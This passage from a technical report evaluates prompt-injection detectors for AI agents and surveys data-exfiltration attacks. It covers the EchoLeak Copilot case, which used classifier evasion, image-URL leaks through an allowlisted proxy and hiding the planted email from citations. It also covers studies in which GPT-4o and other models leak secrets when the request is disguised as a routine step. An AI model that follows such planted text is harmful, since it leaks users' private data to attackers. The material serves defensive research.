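Prompt Guard 2 did best of the three ready-made options on indirect attacks, with the lowest false-positive rate, but it still missed more than 60% of those attacks. It also beat the probe on them, although Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe leads on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. The probe was clearly better than Llama Guard and the judge.

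Llama Guard did well on the task Meta trained it for. At the same 3.0% false-positive rate, it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, while the probe caught 63.9%. Its low score on indirect attacks therefore comes from being trained to detect harmful requests instead.

Prompt Guard 2 detected 100% of attempts to extract a password, but the system prompt may have partly triggered those detections. Every example in that group has the same system prompt, which instructs the model never to reveal the password whatever instructions it receives, and Fomin joined all the messages into one text before running Prompt Guard 2.

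Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of the agent test because they cannot take tool schemas as input. Developers can still use Prompt Guard 2 in an agent by giving it only the text of a tool's response. Chennabasappa and colleagues did this on AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%.

The probe's agent results also need care because all 1,054 InjecAgent examples are attacks, and the harmless texts used to set the false-positive rate are questions, instructions and business emails, with no tool responses. A probe that flagged anything resembling a tool response would score well on this test but be useless in an agent. The results also depend on the underlying model. At a threshold chosen for general use, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while one on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

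Fomin tested ProtectAI separately, without matching false positive rates. ProtectAI caught 8% of indirect attacks and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than four times as many indirect attacks with a tenth of the false positives. On PIDS-Bench, where most attacks are direct, ProtectAI caught more than twice as many as Prompt Guard 2. An operator who chose a detector for an email agent by its PIDS-Bench F1 score would probably choose the wrong one.

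The judge's results depend heavily on its prompt. In a smaller test of four prompts, the judge caught 11% of indirect attacks with the plainest prompt. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93%, but it also flagged 19% of harmless texts overall and 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A prompt with three worked examples gave the best usable result, catching 46% of attacks with a 3.5% false-positive rate. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

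### The main models in late 2026 and their stated limits

Lek and colleagues list the main families of content-safety models as Llama Guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard. These models can overlap with injection detectors. Chennabasappa and colleagues, for example, say Granite Guardian also flags content that could indicate an injection, so anyone choosing a model should check which labels a given version provides.

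Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). Meta built it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*. It can judge text and images together, but Meta did not design it to judge an image alone and does not support images made by AI. Meta optimised it for English and leaves developers to test other languages. According to the Llama 3.2 part of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta did not optimise Llama Guard 3 1B, the version in PIDS-Bench, for code interpreter abuse, the category closest to an attack on an agent's tools.

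Meta lists three limitations of Prompt Guard 2. Attackers can design text to evade it, which is easier because the model is public. Some attacks depend so heavily on the application that a general detector will miss them. The smaller 22-million-parameter version is weaker in languages other than English, because no multilingual version of its base model exists. Mozilla.ai adds that Prompt Guard 2 screens prompts and cannot evaluate a model's replies.

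For an agent that reads email, Prompt Guard 2's definition of "malicious" is a bigger limitation than any of these, and a buyer could easily miss it. Meta opens the model card by stating that Prompt Guard 2 detects both prompt injections and jailbreaks, and defines prompt injection broadly, as manipulating untrusted data to make a model carry out unintended instructions. The restriction to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions appears only in the section on scope.

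Meta suggests two ways to cover the rest. The first is to fine-tune Prompt Guard on the application's own data, which Meta reports improves accuracy and reduces false positives. The second is AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that audits an agent's reasoning, which Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend for subtler attacks. It gives a larger model the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action, and asks whether the action serves the goal. If the agent tried to forward the invoice when the user had asked only for a summary, AlignmentCheck would have the information needed to detect the mismatch. But it runs only after the agent has read the email, needs a large model to work well, and is still experimental.

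## Detecting instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A detector that reads only an email cannot tell a planted request for an invoice from a legitimate one. Labeling such an email "injection" or "harmless" requires an assumption about what the user asked the agent to do.

### When the same sentence is an attack

In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) checked how often an attacker's goal could also be a user's goal. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and in WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and for every task found an ordinary situation in which a user would want the same thing done. For example, after a billing change, a tenant might ask to change who receives a recurring payment. Siu and colleagues conclude that better text classifiers can only improve detection up to a point, because no one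 can prove who wrote a text from the text alone.

It is a low bar, though, that one person can think of an innocent reason. AgentDojo's attacks also contain phrases addressed to the model, which a classifier can learn to recognize, so the ceiling matters most when the attacker leaves those phrases out.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested Prompt Guard 1 and Prompt Guard 2 on 4,200 pairs of business emails, none of which contained override phrases. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause. One email claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to act, while the other made an ordinary request. Prompt Guard 1 distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 with 0.59, both close to guessing.

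The experiment also varied the user's request. The agent should have replied to both emails if the user had asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user had asked only for a summary. The agent's own model, Llama 3.3 70B, made mistakes even though it had the request. When the user wanted only a summary, it still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the others.

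Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, propose a definition that depends on the user's request. Planted content is an indirect injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In their example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims $1,074.99. That claim is an attack because the user told the agent to take the amount from the order record. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false story about the damage would be misinformation but not an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

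A narrower definition covers only instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool outputs into those with instructions that conflict with the user's task, those with instructions that support it, and those with none. A grammar checker that returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant belongs in the supporting group, but many detectors would block it because they treat any instruction as suspicious. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a shopping site's checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. It adds that an instruction in a site's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review.

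Sometimes a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions are in a document that strangers can edit. If the task is to complete the to-do list in a shared file, an attacker only has to add an item. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases from its definition of the problem, along with attacks that need no tool call. These exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 combinations of user task and attack, so even a standard benchmark includes cases that some researchers would not count as attacks.

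Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always supply a false claim that would justify the action if true, and the agent often can't check it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* makes the same point about filters that sort incoming text. To catch a fully developed attack, the filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

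### A new action or a changed detail

He et al. distinguish control-flow attacks, which make the agent do something extra, from data-flow attacks, which change a detail of the action the user requested, such as the amount or the recipient.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one attack that changes which action an agent takes and another that changes only the amount it pays. In the first, the user asks the agent to check that a refund has arrived and move the same amount to savings, but planted text makes it pay a bill instead. A check on outgoing actions could catch this because the user's request doesn't involve paying bills. In the second, the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and an attacker adds a false correction to the transaction total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the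 wrong amount. A detector trained to find instructions has little to detect here because the planted text gives no order.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built 144 such cases from AgentDojo's environments. With no defence, the attacker's value ended up in an executed tool call in 93% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent model and in 58% with GPT-4o. Marking tool outputs as untrusted, a common defence against planted instructions, reduced the Qwen figure only to 69%. Their method traces each value in a proposed call back to the field it came from and checks whether the user's request lets that field decide the value. It cut attack success to 9% and reduced the share of attack-free tasks completed from 90% to 83%. Under attack, the agent completed only 27% of the users' tasks, because the method can block a wrong payment but does not make the correct one.

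Zhang and colleagues show that the wording of planted text affects how well a defence works, even when the harmful result is the same. For each of 90 cases, they wrote attacks that sought the same outcome in different ways, such as demanding an inflated refund outright or falsely stating that the record had already authorised it. They then tested a defence in which a language model removes text that conflicts with the user's request. Across five models, it cut the success rate of outright demands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. On the two models they examined closely, it completely removed 78–85% of the demands, but only 26–34% of the false statements and misleading explanations of what a value meant.

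Undefended success rates differ widely between the two studies, and Zhang and colleagues' attacks averaged 17%. In their cases, the user's request names the record that settles the question, which probably helps a model ignore a competing claim. Neither comparison includes detectors. Most tests of detectors use attacks that demand a new action, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector would notice a changed detail.

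### How Liu obtained harmless and injected outputs

In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen injection detectors on tool outputs. The detectors date from 2023 to 2026 and have 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu started with the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and added newer ones built for agents. The comparison also includes two LLM judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's training data ends six months before the release of the AgentDojo benchmark, so it can't have memorised the benchmark.

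AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran those calls in the simulated environment without a language model and recorded what each tool returned. Nobody had planted instructions in that environment, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, are certain to be harmless.

To get injected outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's attacks in every field that an attacker could write to, reran the same calls and compared each output with the one from the same point in the same task without the attack. Any output that had changed counted as injected. An earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the attack's exact words, had failed because AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats an output. The search labelled every output with one of the main attacks as harmless, so detectors that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

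Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test, BIPIA, has no agent and inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Test | Harmless texts | Injected texts |
|---|---|---|
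| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 585 | 432 |
| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA, attacks reserved for testing | 1,200 | 2,435 |

The 1,017 AgentDojo texts in the table come from replaying 339 outputs with three templates. The same 195 outputs should stay unchanged each time, so the 585 harmless texts are 195 texts counted three times. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector can flag only one of those 195, so a few unusual outputs can move the threshold a lot. The Llama judge's detection rate has a 95% interval from 27% to 75% because a few harmless outputs got high scores.

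Liu also set each detector's threshold using the harmless texts in the same test. Operators have to choose a threshold before they see their traffic, so they should expect somewhat worse results.

### A detector's rank depends on the benchmark

The table gives the share of injected texts that a selection of the detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
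|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs let almost all the attacks through.

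Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which could be due to chance with only fifteen detectors. Prismor did well on one agent benchmark and badly on the other, and Sheltron did the reverse.

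In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared open guardrails on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. A team that chose PIGuard on that basis for an agent like AgentDojo's would either miss nearly every attack or drop a fifth or more of the harmless outputs.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for benchmark text. It contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are complete emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. It includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. It also includes 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which may have helped PIGuard avoid false alarms on them.

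PIGuard's developers followed normal practice by keeping the test attacks out of the training data, and the 95.1% score comes from those attacks alone. But the test attacks come from the same source as the training attacks and appear in the same kinds of document, so the score shows only that PIGuard can handle more text similar to its training data.

A second overlap let Liu separate the effect of training on an attack from that of training on the kind of text around it. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts, typically under 200 characters, with no tool output around them. Having trained on the exact words did not help PIGuard when Liu put all 62 instructions into τ-bench's product names. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

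The same researchers wrote all 62 instructions, so PIGuard could have learned from the 53 something that also helped with the nine, which weakens this comparison. The contrast with BIPIA is stronger evidence. PIGuard caught 95% of new attacks in a familiar kind of document, but about half of familiar attacks in an unfamiliar kind. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data.

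Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, supports this. Its developers trained it on five public collections of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in those collections, but the search could find only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases.

The developers of the other thirteen detectors have published too little for a similar audit, and the form of the input does not fully explain the results. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, although its model card mentions no training on agent data. It probably did well on AgentDojo partly because the attacks there openly address the model and tell it to drop its instructions, much like the direct injections Meta trained it to flag. Prismor, which was also trained on direct injections, did well on AgentDojo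 but badly on τ-bench and BIPIA, where the attacks look less like direct injections.

### Attack goals that escape nearly every detector

BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and Liu used the groups to see which attacks each method missed. Task-irrelevant attacks, which ask the model to do an unrelated and harmless job, were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them after training on BIPIA. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, perhaps because Meta had trained it to flag any out-of-place instruction. No other method caught more than 20%.

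Task-relevant attacks change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by telling it to reverse the text. Sheltron caught 87% of these but only 16% of one of the two groups of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the task-relevant attacks but 61–69% of the code attacks.

An operator might accept some of these misses, since an agent that does an unrelated harmless job wastes the user's time but does not send money to anyone. But these misses are not rare, because many of the disruptive injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on live web pages would fall into these groups.

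All of these figures come from attacks written in advance. He et al. let an automated attacker rewrite its text up to 200 times for each of 61 AgentDojo cases, using feedback from the defended agent. With PIGuard screening the tool outputs of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 52%. Half of the successful attacks took about five attempts or fewer. Few real attackers could watch an agent's responses this closely, but anyone can download an open detector and test wording against it.

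### What knowing the user's request changes

Liu's two judges receive the user's request, which the definitions by Zhang and by Jia depend on. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate. This is far better than most of the older detectors, but no better than Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo and well behind Horizon-Labs, which never receives the request. Liu does not report running the judges without the request, so the effect of including it is unknown.

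The question a judge is asked also limits what it can find. Liu asked only about actions or tasks beyond the user's request, and told the judge to ignore ordinary requests between people. An instruction to reverse the answer is not clearly a new task, which may be why the Qwen judge missed nearly all the task-relevant attacks. In Fomin's tests, adding the name of the threat, indirect injection, to the plainest prompt raised detection from 11.0% to 23.5% and cut false alarms from 1.4% to 0.5%. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it unusable, because the small model ran out of space before it reached a verdict.

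Giving a small classifier the user's request can make it perform worse. Sheltron accepts a separate field for the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe using the field this way. When Liu filled it in, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

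Jia and colleagues trained a detector, AlignSentinel, that takes the user's request into account. It runs the request and the tool output through a language model and records the attention scores, which indicate how strongly each token in the output draws on each token in the request. In the examples they plotted, these scores were lower for outputs with conflicting instructions than for harmless ones. A small classifier then uses the scores to sort the output into one of their three groups. On tool outputs from eight kinds of application, the better version of AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of conflicting instructions and flagged almost nothing else. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 70–100% of the conflicting instructions, depending on the application.

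Much of that gap probably comes from training data. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's texts, and Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on other texts from the same benchmark. A classifier that they trained on the same data, but that didn't use the attention scores, missed nothing in five of the eight applications and at most 17% in the others. AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on an outside benchmark of tool use, though. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through an API don't provide.

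Other evidence suggests that an agent's own model contains a usable signal that it has been exposed to an injected prompt. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes to detect this signal in the model's hidden states. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on attacks and kinds of task not used in training, though a high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-positive rates.

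### False alarms on ordinary tool outputs

False-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. At their default thresholds, Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs, PIGuard flagged 29.5% and JasperLS, a detector from 2023, flagged 78.5%. JasperLS also flagged 93.1% of the clean outputs in τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a one-line confirmation that a password had been changed.

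Detectors' false alarm rates on tool outputs carried over between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but their detection rates did not. A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but under 1% of the tool outputs.

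The outputs most open to attack seem to cause the most false alarms. PIGuard flagged about 100 of the 339 clean outputs, but only about 39 of the 195 that no attack had changed. The other 61 or so must be among the 144 outputs that include text an attacker could write, such as emails and calendar entries, so PIGuard flagged about 42% of these when they were clean. Liu's AgentDojo detection test leaves out the clean versions of these outputs, so its 1% threshold is probably too lenient for detectors like PIGuard.

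Some false positives depend on how text is presented to the detector. AgentDojo's tool outputs are lists of named fields, and when Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% without reducing detection at the default threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling text as a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can make such changes for free, but they did not make up for a poorly matched detector. With the field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks.

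### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Suppose a detector flags a share f of harmless outputs, and a task needs n outputs. Each output passes with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so

share of tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − f)^n

AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of the outputs. If it flagged each one independently, it would flag at least one output in about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5). Liu counted these tasks and got 69.1%.

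| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), AgentDojo | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

When the formula is wrong, it predicts too many blocked tasks, and there are two reasons to expect this. First, false alarms cluster within tasks. A detector that wrongly flags one list of emails will probably flag the next one in the same task, but a task can only be blocked once. Second, tasks vary in length, and using the average length overstates the number blocked because short tasks reduce that number by more than long tasks increase it.

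A flagged output doesn't always ruin the task. He and colleagues found that an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 57.6% of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks without a detector and 34.8% with PIGuard. The agent therefore lost about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise do. Liu counts 59.8% as blocked, so the agent probably managed without some of the dropped outputs.

Longer tasks are more likely to be blocked. Tasks in AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark, take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo. If ProtectAI v2 also flagged 30.1% of outputs in AgentDyn, the formula would predict that it blocks 92% of tasks. AgentDyn's tasks also require the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as the request to log in, which gives a detector another reason to raise an alarm. Li and colleagues found that ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced the share of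 tasks completed to nearly zero.

An operator can also use the formula in reverse to set a target false positive rate. If each task needs 30 tool outputs and the operator will accept losing 1% of tasks, the detector can flag only about 0.03% of harmless outputs, or one in 3,000. Liu's tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but a detector with a true rate of 0.2% would have about a 5% chance of also flagging none.

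## Why data theft may not look like an attack

Most of the attacks in the detector tests above try to make an agent do an extra job for the attacker, such as paying a stranger. Data exfiltration, which sends private data to a place the attacker can read, can require a much smaller change in what the agent does. An agent can summarise a web page as its user asked and, in the same step, include a private value in the address of a web request. The planted text that causes this may read like a technical detail of the job.

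### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can reach private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining all three. GitHub's own connector for agents met all the conditions by itself. It could read public issue reports that anyone can write, open the user's private code, and publish a proposed change for anyone to see. An email agent meets them too, because an inbox holds both private data and messages from strangers, and the agent can send email.

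The theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route the data took out. People who combine tools from different makers don't get this protection, because no vendor controls the whole set.

### How data gets out

The most obvious way to steal data through an agent is a tool call, such as sending an email or posting to a website. A request that only fetches a page can also carry data, because the site receives the full address the agent requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log these addresses. An attacker who runs the site only has to get the agent to put private data in the address, then read the log.

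An agent with no such tools can still show its user a link with private data in the address, and the data leaks only if the user clicks. Kale and Vishwanath cite a 2024 case in which Slack AI read a message planted in a public channel and gave its user a link containing text from private channels. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 survey of prompt injection, describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar one in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

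Images and link previews can leak data without a click. A browser fetches an image as soon as a reply displays it, and many messaging apps fetch any linked page to show its title and thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that when an agent posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app requests the address immediately, so the data in it is gone before the user has read the message. The default Telegram settings of OpenClaw, a popular agent, exposed users to this leak, and changing one line of its configuration fixed the problem.

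An agent's reply can leak data to an attacker if someone other than the user can read it, as when the agent answers customers' emails or posts in a shared channel. A secret in a reply that only the user reads has not reached the attacker.

Sometimes the request that leaks the data never passes through the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a controlled attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. A crafted email made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an attacker's URL with that data in it. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and its employees' browsers could have missed it.

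### The 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats. Anyone can email an employee, so an outsider can add text that Copilot may read. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that one email was enough to extract data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account.

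The email first had to pass Microsoft's injection classifiers. The researchers wrote its instructions as if to the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifiers let it through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many common office topics. When the employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot's search could return the email along with genuine documents.

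The instructions made Copilot take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image in its reply. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its replies, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it was given, and so passed the data to the researchers' server. The employee only had to ask an ordinary question. The email also contained a request not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source.

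According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft finished the fix in May. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack that had used the flaw against a customer.

Ravia argues that the email was inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect because its instructions could pass for instructions to a person. Good training data for such cases is also scarce. Ravia thinks the better warning sign was that text from outside the organisation referred to data inside it, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". This is a reasonable clue, since a thief usually has to describe what to collect. But a customer who asks for a copy of the latest contract also refers to internal data, so the clue would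 raise false alarms in many inboxes. Aim sells a guardrail based on this idea.

### Two meanings of "exfiltration"

A detector can score very well on "data exfiltration" without having been tested on thefts like this one. In many detection datasets, the term means asking a model to reveal its own instructions or other protected content. Shire and Kim define the category this way in PIDS-Bench, where it makes up 13% of the attacks. The attacker is usually the user, and the stolen text appears in the reply. In an agent, exfiltration means sending data to someone else.

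Detectors fine-tuned on PIDS-Bench catch nearly every attack of the first kind. Shire and Kim trained two models, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, on the benchmark's data and tested them on a set with similar numbers of each type of attack.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Caught by DeBERTa-v3 | Caught by DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 200 | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| False context | 200 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
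| Role-play | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Data exfiltration | 200 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Injection in tool calls or responses | 152 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Encoded text | 145 | 99.9% | 100% |

The detectors flagged 1.3% and 2.9% of the harmless prompts in the same set. These are the best results in this report for any detector on so many types of attack, but the test attacks come from the same sources as the training attacks. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased many of the encoded and tool-based attacks, so Shire and Kim treat the results for those two types as upper bounds. The types also overlap. A rule assigned each attack to the first type it matched, starting with direct override, so an attack that overrides instructions to extract data counts as an override.

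Prompt Guard 2's high scores on password-extraction games also measure detection of the first kind of data theft, in which someone requests protected content. Such a request usually has to name the content, which gives a detector something to learn. A planted instruction that causes an agent to send data out may describe it as something else.

### The same leak as a routine technical step

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tests how much the description matters. An agent receives a made-up secret and a request to summarise a web page. Its policy forbids revealing the secret to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted server. The agent reads the page and takes a single action, either posting data to an address or finishing with a message. The tools only record the attempted action, so no data leaves the machine.

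Each trial used a clean version of the page and one with planted text. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret on the clean page and leaked it on the page with planted text. This rules out cases in which the agent would have leaked the secret anyway.

The first tests used ten openly worded kinds of attack, including direct commands, hidden page text, fake policy notices, encoded instructions and social engineering. GPT-4o leaked data in none of 200 trials. GPT-4o-mini leaked in 10%, all from one kind of attack, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 19.5%. These figures alone would mislead a buyer into concluding that a more capable model solves the problem.

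Rahman and Kim then tested eight versions of the same leak, changing how the planted text presented it. In five, the secret appeared to be a required part of a routine technical step, such as a field the system needs to process a request. In two others, the attacker's server had a name resembling the trusted one. The eighth had no disguise.

| Presentation of the leak | GPT-4o leaked | GPT-4o-mini leaked |
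|---|---|---|
| No disguise (20 trials) | 0% | 0% |
| Secret as part of a routine step (100 trials) | 42% | 60% |
| Destination that looks trusted (40 trials) | 55% | 100% |
| All versions (160 trials) | 40% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o leaked data in 64 of the 160 trials (40%), or 46% if we exclude the undisguised version, which never worked. Success rates for individual versions ranged from 0% to 100%, and one that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o-mini. In the same tests, three of four small open models from other companies leaked far more often when the text disguised the leak, with Gemma 2 9B rising from 22% to 86%. The fourth, Mistral 7B, barely changed, at 26.0% and 27.5%.

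These averages depend on the particular pages Rahman and Kim wrote. They rewrote one of the most successful versions five times, and the rewrites' success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. But an attacker can try several wordings. Rahman and Kim calculate that three attempts chosen at random from the five would include at least one success 96% of the time.

That figure applies to an attacker who already has a method that works. Rahman and Kim also wrote 13 pretexts from scratch, and none of them succeeded in 130 trials. Some of the same ideas worked up to 60% of the time when placed in a page that had already proved effective. The hard part for an attacker is therefore finding a page that works. Defenders could add rules for known pages, as with any keyword filter, but a few rewordings would get past those rules.

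### Why the confidentiality policy made little difference

One explanation is that the disguise causes the model to disregard its confidentiality policy. To test this, Rahman and Kim reran the attacks on GPT-4o with and without the policy. In this run, the disguised leak succeeded in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it. The open attacks never succeeded in either case.

The six-point difference is smaller than the eight-point gap between this run and the earlier 40% result from the same set-up, so the policy had little or no measurable effect. GPT-4o apparently ignored openly worded commands even without the policy, and followed the disguised ones because they read like part of the job. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model confused instructions with data, as in other indirect injections.

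A broader policy did work. When it forbade the agent to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the secret "in any form", GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 120 trials. With the same list of forbidden actions but without the general phrase, it leaked the secret in 39 of 80. A developer can easily add the phrase, but a defense that depends so heavily on a few words is a poor way to protect anything valuable.

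The study tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and small open models, so current frontier models may resist these wordings. Its agent takes only one step, while a real one could react to a refusal or spread the secret over several calls. The secret is a random string that the task never needs, so any outgoing request that contains it is clearly a leak, but many real secrets, such as a customer's address, can legitimately be sent to some places and not others.

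Rahman and Kim also tried four disguised pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account. None of the 48 valid trials leaked a secret, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. They could not tell whether the protection came from a different model, a filter or stricter instructions. The test counted only secrets that appeared in the reply, so it did not measure leaks through requests sent elsewhere.

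### A judge told what to look for

A model could easily detect the disguised pages when that was its only task. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o-mini each page and asked whether it contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages, disguised and undisguised, and none of the clean ones. When the same model acted as an agent, it had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials on these attacks.

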